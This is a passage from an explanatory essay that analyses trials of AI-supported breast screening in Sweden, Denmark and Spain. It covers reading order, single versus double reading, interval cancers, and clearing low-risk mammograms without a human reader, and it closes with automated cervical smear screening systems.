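That may not be true everywhere. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a Norwegian study of batch size, found a small fall in cancer detection over a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that detection fell by 0.2 per 1,000 readings, or 5%, over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. They caution that the study was purely observational and that radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

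Other research has studied the order in which radiologists read mammograms. Gommers's doctoral thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), drew on visual adaptation, the eye's adjustment to what it has just seen. After a run of similar breasts, an abnormality might stand out more. The experiment first appeared in *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen Dutch screening radiologists read the same 150 examinations, half of which showed a cancer, in three sessions at least two weeks apart. One session used a random order, one ran from the least dense breasts to the densest, and one used a neural network to place similar-looking mammograms next to each other.

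Reading cases in order of breast density helped slightly. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.92 to 0.93, with a gain for 12 of the 13 radiologists. Sensitivity stayed at 81%, and the median reading time fell from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds, although five radiologists were slower. The neural network's order did not help, and reading took slightly longer. That order happened to begin with 22 cancers in a row, which made it an extreme version of sorting by suspicion. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, but the radiologists knew that the set contained many cancers, so a run of cancers was less informative than it would be in real screening.

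Gommers suggests sorting examinations by AI score, with the highest first, but knew of nobody who had tested this. She reasons that radiologists would expect more cancers while reading the high-scoring examinations, and would read most cancers before their vigilance declined. Some PRAIM radiologists read the examinations tagged normal first. Radiologists found 98% of the cancers in the untagged list. If the English pattern holds, those who read that list second started it with a stricter criterion, after a long run of normal mammograms, and a 20-minute break would only partly have reset the criterion.

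This could even have made the AI in PRAIM look better than it was. Radiologists who switched programs after the tagged examinations read the untagged ones in their usual program, so those cases could count towards the control group. If these radiologists had become too strict by then, the control group would have found fewer cancers than it should have. The adjustment could not correct for that, because the researchers matched on the tag and the readers but not on reading order. This is only a possibility, since the English readers became stricter without measurably missing more cancers.

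A screening programme could test sorted lists in the same way as the English trial, by having the software randomly choose the order each time a radiologist opens a batch.

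## Breast screening in Sweden and Denmark: one reader instead of two for low-risk cases

In the German study, two radiologists still read each mammogram, even those the software had tagged normal. In southern Sweden, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used one reader instead of two for about nine in ten women in its AI group. It also avoided the German study's main weakness, because radiologists did not choose which women's mammograms the AI would score.

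Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The system assigned each woman only after the radiographer had taken her images. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, 127 opted out, so the participants closely resembled the usual screening population.

### How the score decided who read what

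The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, the same version as in the Norwegian replay. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the reading rules in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an interim report on the first 80,000 women. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion, as is usual in that region.

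The software also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more. Readers looked at the images first without the marks and then with them.

| Score | Readers | Marks on images | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software gave no score to another 306 examinations, which staff read in the ordinary way.

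Sorting examinations by score concentrated the detected cancers in the double-reading list. Radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 examinations on that list, about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list, and about one in 200 in the control group.

### Telling readers the risk on purpose

Lång and colleagues wanted to exploit automation bias, which designers of AI tools usually try to limit. They expected readers who knew a woman's risk was low to raise fewer false alarms, and readers who knew it was high to miss fewer cancers. Psychologists had seen these shifts in decision criterion when they varied prevalence.

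Radiologists saw the score of every examination, in the worklist and alongside the images. The system flagged examinations that scored above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, as "10H". The researchers told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Readers recalled 189 of the 490 women with a 10H flag, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, which suggests either that most of the false alarms were easy to spot or that radiologists trusted their own judgement over the flag.

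On the single-reading list, radiologists recalled 1.2% of women. About a quarter of those recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The software cannot provide this safeguard because it analyzes only the images.

The experiments on rare targets suggest that readers who know a list is low-risk will miss more of the few cancers in it. The trial is only a weak test of this. Its readers found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 among examinations that scored 1 to 7. In the Norwegian replay, a single reader who did not know the scores would have found about 0.3 per 1,000 in the same range. But Norwegian screening found more cancers overall, and six cancers are too few to support any conclusion.

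### More cancers from 44% fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers radiologists found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers. Nordic Life Science's *AI* gives the counts behind the interval-cancer rates.

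| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%) with 44.2% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so they recalled only about seven more healthy women.

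Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (confined to the milk ducts). The in situ cancers raise concern about overdiagnosis, meaning treatment for something that would never have harmed the woman. The trial is fairly reassuring on this point, because about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

The saving in hours is probably smaller than 44%, because the trial mostly removed second readings of easy mammograms, which German radiologists read faster than the rest. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. They assumed 50 examinations an hour for every list and estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women.

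The interim safety rule was also lax. The researchers would have considered stopping the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 per 1,000 or lower. The control group's rate was 5.1 per 1,000, so the AI group's rate could have been almost 40% lower without triggering the rule.

### Interval cancers as a test of missed cases

A higher detection rate does not show that single reading was safe. Extra cancers found on the double-reading list could hide cancers missed on the single-reading list. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm.

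Interval cancers help with both problems. They are usually found because a woman notices symptoms, so detecting them doesn't depend on the software or the screening radiologist. Some interval cancers grew after the screen, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups. If single readers missed many more cancers, more women in the AI group should have developed symptoms.

Counting interval cancers is an incomplete test because a slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next screen. Better reading can also prevent only some interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

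In Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7 gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers and the newer version 2.1 to 44.5%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The newer version did better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving the top score to 93.5% of them instead of 87.1%. Two Norwegian readers had missed the interval cancers, and under the Swedish rules more than half of those cancers would have gone to a single reader.

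Comparing interval-cancer rates between programmes is risky, because the rate depends on the women's ages and on how often they attend screening. Slides by Vejborg (2026), who heads screening in Copenhagen, list 327 interval cancers among 114,421 women whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists in 2014 and 2015. That is 2.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 in the Swedish control group.

### Why the trial did not show a 12% reduction

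The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group than in the control group (a ratio of 0.88). The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), had defined success as a rate no more than 20% above the control group's. This non-inferiority design is sensible when the new method has another advantage, such as less work. The 20% margin is a value judgement, and in this trial it would have meant accepting about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women in return for fewer readings.

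Whether the trial met that margin depends on the uncertainty in the ratio, which comes almost entirely from the small number of interval cancers. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

lower end = 0.88 ÷ k and upper end = 0.88 × k, where k = exp(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 1.35

This gives 0.65 to 1.18, the same interval that Gommers and colleagues report. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show a reduction, which would require the whole interval to lie below 1. If AI-supported reading made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 41% of such trials.

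The trial passed narrowly. With so few interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval could fall below 1.20 only if the observed ratio was below about 0.89. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed. By the same approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would also have made it fail. The best estimate still favours AI, so this is not evidence of harm, but the trial was too small to give a firm answer about interval cancers in either direction.

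Some news reports presented the result as a proven benefit. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the technology reduces interval cancers by 12%. Nordic Life Science reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, which is accurate as a count of what happened in the trial. The expert paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. A trial would need more than a million women to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 12% reduction.

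The same caution applies to reports of fewer aggressive interval cancers. The AI group had 38 interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or at a more advanced tumour stage, compared with 48 in the control group. It had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). But sensitivity here is the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from extra detections.

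In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that radiologists in the AI group found cancers of a kind that went undetected in the control group, including some that might never have caused symptoms. The next screening round should help distinguish early detection from the other explanations, because cancers like those found early in the AI group should then turn up in the control group. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round.

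### What the trial cannot separate

In the AI group, most women had one reader instead of two. Readers knew the scores, saw marks on some images, worked from sorted lists and were told to recall the highest-risk women. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences from the control group, so it can't show what each one contributed.

Taking away a reader cannot by itself increase detection, so the extra cancers must have come from the other changes, or partly from chance. Those changes may also have hidden some loss from single reading. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Across the AI group, that would mean a loss of about 23 cancers, but the real loss was probably much smaller because the women at highest risk kept two readers. A service that added the marks and kept both readers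 for everyone might therefore have found a few more cancers than MASAI did, but without saving any readings.

The marks and scores may also have helped readers find cancer in examinations that scored 10, but examinations that scored 1 to 7 had no marks, and their low scores could only reassure the reader.

Lång and colleagues write that access to the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, citing an unchanged false-positive rate. This is weak evidence, because harmful reliance on a low score would cause missed cancers and tend to lower the false-positive rate.

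During the trial, the team did not run the AI software on the control group's mammograms. Lång told Allegretto that they are now doing so, to compare how readers performed on low-risk and high-risk examinations in both groups. They want to test whether AI led to fewer false positives among the low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers among the high-risk ones. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in hindsight.

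This should show whether the AI group missed cancers among the women with low scores. It will not separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores, since the reader could see a score on every examination with marks. The control group could help show the effect of knowing the score, if the records include the first reader's opinion. First readers there judged the images alone and without AI, so their decisions on low-scoring examinations would show what a single reader finds without being told the risk is low. Hiding the scores from a random half of readers would test this effect more directly.

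The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so that differences in skill would not favour one group. Fourteen of them had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and the trial barred anyone with two years or less from reading alone. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more accuracy when it drops the second reader. Nordic Life Science reports that several Swedish regions have already introduced AI-supported mammography.

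### Copenhagen before and after

The screening programme in the Capital Region of Denmark introduced a similar system in November 2021, outside a trial. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after it. Hall (2024) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.1.

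Before the change, two radiologists read every mammogram. Afterwards, one of 19 senior breast radiologists read the likely normal ones alone, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. A mammogram counted as likely normal if its AI score was 5 or less. The programme raised this limit to 7 in May 2022, so the results combine screenings done under both limits.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
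| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Healthy women recalled | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |

Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings. The saving was smaller than in Sweden because only about two-thirds of the women had a single reader.

False recalls fell in Copenhagen but stayed level in MASAI, which is the largest difference between the two studies. Copenhagen had more room to reduce them because it recalled 3.1% of women before AI, compared with about 2% in the Swedish control group. The Swedish researchers had also told readers to recall nearly everyone in the top 1% by risk, which tends to increase false recalls.

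Lauritzen and colleagues compared different women at different times, so anything else that changed could have affected the results. The median time since a woman's previous screen rose by 18%, from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it. Detection also rose by 18%. If the number of detectable cancers grows in proportion to the time between screens, the longer interval alone could account for the whole increase.

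That is probably too pessimistic. Cancers that have had longer to grow should be larger, but the share of tumours measuring 1 cm or less rose from 127 of 347 to 164 of 365. A longer gap between screens also does not obviously explain why radiologists recalled fewer healthy women. AI support probably contributed, but the study cannot show how much.

The study also could not test whether the senior radiologists missed more cancers when they read alone. Some women had only 180 days of follow-up, which is too short for most interval cancers to appear. A lower recall rate is good news if readers became better at dismissing harmless findings, but it would look the same at first if they had also started to dismiss cancers. In a statement from RSNA, Lauritzen called for more research on long-term outcomes and overdiagnosis. EMJ reported that his team also planned to measure separately the effects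 of sorting the mammograms, giving readers AI support and letting the software see a woman's earlier images.

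## Breast screening in Córdoba: low-risk mammograms with no human reader

In the Swedish and Danish programmes, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Researchers at Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, tested leaving the low-risk ones unread. Their trial, AITIC, ran within the local screening programme from March 2022 to January 2024. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her co-workers published the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

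### What the simulations predicted

Several teams had already used old mammograms to estimate how many cancers would be missed if AI cleared low-risk examinations without a human reader. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues found that a cautious threshold would cut the workload by 17% and exclude 1% of the examinations with cancer from human reading.

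A Stockholm team led by Karin Dembrower reported a much better trade-off. They ran a program from Lunit on the mammograms of 7,364 women, 547 of whom had a cancer diagnosis (Ridley, *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*). Clearing the 60% of mammograms with the lowest scores would have missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Clearing 70% would have missed 0.3% of them, and clearing 80% would have missed 2.6%. Those percentages fit 0, 1 and 9 of 347 cancers, and even if none of the 347 were missed, the true miss rate could be nearly 1%.

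Dembrower's team also proposed using the time saved to offer MRI scans to women with very high scores whose mammograms two radiologists had judged normal. The top 5% of scores included 53 of 200 women who later had an interval cancer, and 121 of 347 whose cancer was found at the next screen. MRI would not have found all of these cancers, since some were probably too small at the time.

The Córdoba group's own simulation, *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021), used 15,987 screening visits at which women had both an ordinary two-dimensional mammogram and tomosynthesis. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin slices, so that overlapping tissue hides less. It also takes longer to read, about 64 seconds against 25 according to AuntMinnie, and clearing low-risk examinations without a human reader was partly a way to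 make up that time. Double reading of every two-dimensional mammogram took 222 hours and found 67% of the cancers. Tomosynthesis with about 70% of examinations cleared would have taken 156 hours and found 84%.

In that simulation, the software also recalled women whom it scored as highly suspicious and the radiologists had let go. Even with those extra recalls, the recall rate fell by about 17%. A Danish simulation with a similar design, described in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, produced 25% fewer false positives and 63% less reading. (Allegretto (2022), in *AI aids with breast screening reduces workload for radiologists*, names its leader as Andreas Lauritzen, who later evaluated the Copenhagen programme.)

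Raya-Povedano and colleagues in Córdoba acknowledged that their simulation could not show how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of examinations. In AITIC, radiologists did this, and recall went up.

### Both strategies on every woman

The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. It excluded women with breast implants and women with symptoms, according to the registration reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. Excluding women with symptoms made it safer to clear mammograms without a human reader than it would be in an ordinary programme. In MASAI, reported symptoms prompted about a quarter of the recalls from the single-reading list.

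The team assessed each examination under two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently, without AI or a consensus meeting. In the other, Transpara 1.7 labelled examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The team had fixed this threshold in the registered protocol, which BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reproduces.

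Radiologists read even the examinations that the software had cleared, so their decisions show which detectable cancers would have been missed if those examinations had gone unread. MASAI's control group could not show this. Doctors confirmed some cancers that only one strategy had flagged, so the programme must have recalled women flagged by either strategy.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because both strategies are tested on the same cancers and only the cases where they disagree create uncertainty. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts.

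| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy found 228 ÷ 198 = 1.15 times as many cancers. For paired data, a standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval divides and multiplies that ratio by

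k = exp(1.96 × √[(24 + 54) ÷ (198 × 228)]) ≈ 1.08

This gives an increase of 6 to 25%, close to the published 6.6 to 24.4%. If the same counts had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women each, the interval would have run from a 5% decrease to a 39% increase.

The non-inferiority margin was 5% in relative terms for both detection and recall. For detection, the AI strategy could lose no more than about ten cancers in 198. It met this margin easily and was also significantly better. Recall did not meet the margin. It was 14.8% higher, with a confidence interval of 9.0 to 20.6%, so even the lower end of the interval exceeds 5%. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, mistakenly reports that recall achieved non-inferiority.

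### Eleven cancers among the cleared examinations

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. In 13 of these cases, the software had sent the examination to the readers, who did not recall the woman. In the other 11, the software had cleared the examination without a human reader. Overall, the software cleared 4% of the 252 known cancers and 64% of all examinations.

OncoDaily describes most of the 11 cancers as subtle. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 91% of them had been detected by only one of the two standard readers, which fits ten of the 11. Subtle cancers can still be dangerous, though, and the published accounts do not break the 11 down by size or type, whereas Lång and her co-workers did so for the seven cancers lost in their Swedish examinations.

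Judging by the 91%, a Swedish-style arrangement in which one of the two readers, chosen at random, read the cleared examinations would have found about six of the 11 cancers. That assumes she read them as carefully as before, which is doubtful if she knew that the software had scored them low.

ScreenPoint's article unfairly compares the 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI, and Elías-Cabot's team makes the same comparison to defend clearing. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, not 11. More importantly, AI-supported readers found the 54 in examinations that the software had passed on to them, so a programme could have that support without clearing any examinations.

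The two parts of the AI strategy look very different when taken separately:

| | Cancers found | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading of everything | 198 | 62,602 |
| Clearing scores 1–7, no AI support for the rest | 187 | 22,768 |
| Clearing scores 1–7, AI support for the rest (AITIC) | 228 | 22,768 |
| AI support for scores 8–10, standard reading of scores 1–7 | 239 | 62,602 |

The second and fourth rows are calculated from the trial's counts and assume that readers would have made the same decisions in each arrangement. On that assumption, clearing alone would have lost 5.6% of the cancers, more than the trial's margin allowed. The gain from AI support was almost four times the loss from clearing.

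Clearing the low-risk examinations without a human reader would save about 40,000 readings but miss 11 cancers. At the reading speeds in the group's earlier study, those readings would take about 470 hours, or 43 hours for each cancer found. The true figure is probably lower, because easy examinations take less time. The readers of the other examinations needed little more than an hour per cancer. A service with a backlog could well find more than 11 cancers by spending the 470 hours elsewhere, though the 11 women whose cancers were missed would not benefit. Marina Álvarez Benito, one of the trial's researchers, suggested extending screening to other age groups and adding tomosynthesis, according to Europa Press' *La IA incrementa en un 15% la tasa de detección de cáncer*.

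### Why more women were recalled

The software passed 11,384 examinations to the readers, of which at least 241 showed a cancer. That is one in 47, compared with one in 124 among all participants. The experiments on prevalence predict that readers will use a looser criterion when cancers are more common, and therefore recall more participants.

The total recall figures understate how much more often readers recalled women when supported by AI. The AI strategy recalled nobody from the examinations that the software cleared, so all of its roughly 1,720 recalls came from the 11,384 examinations on the enriched list. Standard readers recalled about 1,500 women, including some whose examinations the software had cleared. If those women made up 17% of the recalls, matching the drop in the group's simulation, standard readers recalled about 1,250 women from the enriched list, and AI-supported readers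 recalled nearly 40% more.

On these rough numbers, the criterion (c) moved from +0.3 to −0.3, and discriminability (d′) rose from 2.1 to 2.7. Both d′ values are too high because they leave out cancers that both strategies missed, but the direction of each change is probably right. Readers became more willing to recall women and better at choosing which ones to recall.

The share of recalled women who had cancer supports this, since it should have fallen if readers had only become more willing to recall. In AITIC, about 222 extra recalls led to 30 extra cancers being found, a rate of 13.5%, which is the same as before. Enrichment could explain the first change but hardly the second, which more likely came from the AI's scores and marks.

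AI support could also have loosened the criterion for recall, since a mark on an image is a reason to recall someone. AITIC cannot separate the two causes, because no readers had AI support on an unfiltered list. The group had studied that arrangement earlier in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a year of double reading with AI support, from March 2021 to March 2022, just before the trial began. Some of the trial's radiologists may therefore have grown used to the software, which could have made their unaided reading slightly worse and the AI strategy look better.

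The AI strategy recalled about 190 more healthy women and found 30 more cancers. That is around six extra recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer, well below the 111 that Fan and colleagues' European exchange rate would accept. The value of finding those cancers is less certain. The strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, or about 16 and 14 extra cases. Overdiagnosis is a greater concern here because almost half of the extra cancers were in situ, a larger share than in MASAI, and the invasive cancers included a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

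### Two-dimensional images and tomosynthesis

The results differed sharply between the two types of image. (An account in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* wrongly calls them consistent.)

| | Two-dimensional | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 | +1.6 | No significant change |
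| Change in recall rate | +1.3 points | No significant change |
| Cancers cleared by the software | 2 | 9 |

Two-dimensional examinations account for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers and nearly all of the extra recalls. Nine of the 11 cancers the software cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations, although it cleared slightly fewer of those examinations than two-dimensional ones. About one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations had a known cancer, compared with one in 5,400 cleared two-dimensional ones. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

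Radiologists see more in tomosynthesis, so they can find more faint cancers that the software could overlook. Transpara may also be weaker on these images. According to Allegretto, the researchers called for more work on how AI performs in tomosynthesis. In the group's earlier simulation, however, sensitivity was non-inferior with both types of image.

The tomosynthesis totals were stable, but the cancers found and the women recalled were not all the same. To make up for nine cancers in examinations the software cleared, AI-supported readers must have found about as many that the standard readers missed. They must also have recalled extra women to replace those whom the standard readers recalled from the cleared examinations. But their recall rate rose less than that of readers with two-dimensional images, although the software had enriched both lists by similar amounts. Enrichment alone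 should have affected both rates similarly, which is another reason to think that AI support mattered more than enrichment.

### What both strategies missed

The paired design gives no information yet about cancers that neither strategy found. When interval cancers appear, each one will lower the sensitivity of both strategies but leave the ratio of their sensitivities at 228 to 198. Interval cancers will also show how many more cancers the software had cleared, because the 11 are only the net loss.

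Unlike MASAI, this study cannot show which strategy would have led to fewer interval cancers, because doctors diagnosed all 252 women with known cancers, including the 24 whom the AI strategy would have sent home. Nobody can observe how many of those 24 would have developed symptoms before their next screen, or how many of the 54 would never have developed symptoms.

Two radiologists working without AI read every mammogram the software cleared, so the trial measured the software's mistakes without exposing any woman to them. That was the ethical way to begin, but the trial doesn't show what would change without those readings. It was open-label, and radiologists who know that colleagues are reading the same mammograms in parallel may behave differently from those who are the last check.

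A radiologist also notices blurred images and badly positioned breasts. Elías-Cabot and her co-workers write that before a service leaves a large share of examinations without a human reader, it would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software. The fixed threshold also needs monitoring, because scores of 1 to 7 covered 64% of examinations in Córdoba and 76% in MASAI with the same version of the program. A service therefore cannot assume that it will clear the same share of examinations, or miss the same share of cancers, as another.

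### From trial to routine screening

AI would replace radiologists for the 64% of women whose mammograms nobody would read, although the Spanish radiologists' society presented it as an "ally" rather than a substitute when it announced the results. ScreenPoint says that Transpara's European certificate and US clearance do not cover reading mammograms without a radiologist.

Specialists remain divided on whether AI should replace human readings. El Periódico's *La inteligencia artificial detecta un 30% más de cánceres de mama* (2026) reports a debate on the question at a European breast cancer conference in Barcelona, a few days after the trial was published. The Dutch radiologist Ritse Mann argued that he had better ways to spend his time than reading screening mammograms. Solveig Hofvind, from Norway, said "not yet", because most of the evidence comes from controlled settings and practice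 varies widely between programmes.

Andalusia, Córdoba's own region, is an example of how wide that variation is. It screened more than 408,000 women in 2024, sent 34,000 of them (8.3%) for further tests and found 4.46 cancers per 1,000, according to Diario Córdoba's *El SAS usará IA como "ayuda" para la lectura de "un mínimo* (2026). The standard readers in AITIC recalled 4.8% and found 6.3 per 1,000. If recall rose by the same proportion across Andalusia, hospitals would have to do further tests on about 5,000 more women a year.

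In April 2026 the Andalusian health service invited bids for software to analyse at least 2.3 million examinations, at a cost of more than €5.8 million. The service describes the software as an aid to reading in a programme with double reading, not as a way to close cases. The union UGT still objected that patients need a specialist to look at their mammograms promptly, and that this requires more staff. The contract is part of the regional government's response to an earlier failure to give 2,317 women correct information about their screening results, which faster reading would not have prevented.

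## Cervical smears: archiving slides without human review

By 1998, 24 years before the Córdoba trial left mammograms unread, some US laboratories could let software close cervical smear cases without human review. These slides of cells from the neck of the womb can show the early changes that lead to cancer. Normally, a cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the whole slide under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. US rules limit each person to 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours.

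### A quarter of the slides left unread

NeoPath, a company in Washington State, developed AutoPap, a machine that scanned smears and ranked them by how abnormal they looked. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates AutoPap's first approval to 29 September 1995. That approval covered only a second check on slides that people had already read as negative.

NeoPath then applied to use AutoPap before any human review. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company later submitted data from about 31,500 slides, as Citeline's *In Brief* reports, and the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998.

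Under the approval terms reproduced in BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could use it only on conventional smears that they had not designated "high risk". A later approval, reproduced in PubAnnotation, kept both percentages and added one kind of liquid-based slide, made by rinsing the cells into fluid first.

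AutoPap reduced the number of readings by at most about 18%, although it archived a quarter of the slides. A laboratory that had 1,000 slides and re-read 10% of them for quality control would need 1,100 readings. With AutoPap it would need 750 first readings and at least 150 second readings, or at least 900 in all.

As in recent breast screening trials, the lowest-ranked cases get less human reading and the highest-ranked get more. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the system produced fewer false negatives and false positives than current practice in a trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. That result is for the whole system, so, as in the breast screening trials, it could hide additional missed abnormalities among the cleared slides.

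### Twenty-two fields of view

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, selects which parts of each slide a person looks at, but doesn't clear any slides. In the procedure described in Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System* labelling, the machine scans the slide for features such as unusually dark cell nuclei and stores the positions of 22 fields of view. A motorised microscope then takes the cytotechnologist from one field to the next. She reports the slide as negative if she sees nothing abnormal, but must search the entire slide if she marks anything.

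A full search covers about 120 fields, so on most slides more than four-fifths of the area is never seen by a person. This is filtering within a single case. Every woman's slide has a human reader, and the laboratory records a human reading, but software has already filtered out most of what the reader would have seen.

AutoPap therefore leaves the cytotechnologist fewer slides, but she searches each one as before. Even if it clears a quarter of the slides and misses no abnormal ones, abnormal slides become only 1.3 times as common among the rest. With ThinPrep, she has the same number of slides, but abnormal fields can be up to five and a half times as common among the fields she views.

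Cytyc tested the system on slides from 10,359 women at four US laboratories. Cytotechnologists read each slide manually and then, at least 48 days later, with the system. Sensitivity for any abnormality rose from 75.6% to 82.0%, while results for more serious categories did not differ significantly. The reference standard was a panel of pathologists who reviewed the same slides, so the trial could show whether readers recognised abnormal cells but not how many women had disease.

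In a separate study, Cytyc ran 33 slides from women with cancer through the machine. Cytotechnologists who saw only the fields it selected found abnormal cells on all 33. This is good evidence that the machine can locate cancer cells, but weak evidence about routine reading, because every slide was abnormal and the readers' task was to count abnormal cells.

### Two hundred slides a day

Cytyc's labelling allowed up to 200 slides a day with the machine, twice the manual limit. According to Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, the company based this number on hourly rates from the trial, scaled up to an eight-hour day. Six of the eight cytotechnologists had averaged only 4.2 to 6.1 hours of screening a day. The fastest had averaged 4.2 hours, and their rate was scaled up to 230 slides a day. Nobody had read that many slides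 in an actual day, and the timings left out checking patients' histories and entering results.

Elsheikh, who chaired a task force for the American Society of Cytopathology, calculated that a workload of 200 slides a day would allow 144 seconds per slide. Handling and computer work take 91 of those seconds, leaving 53 for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

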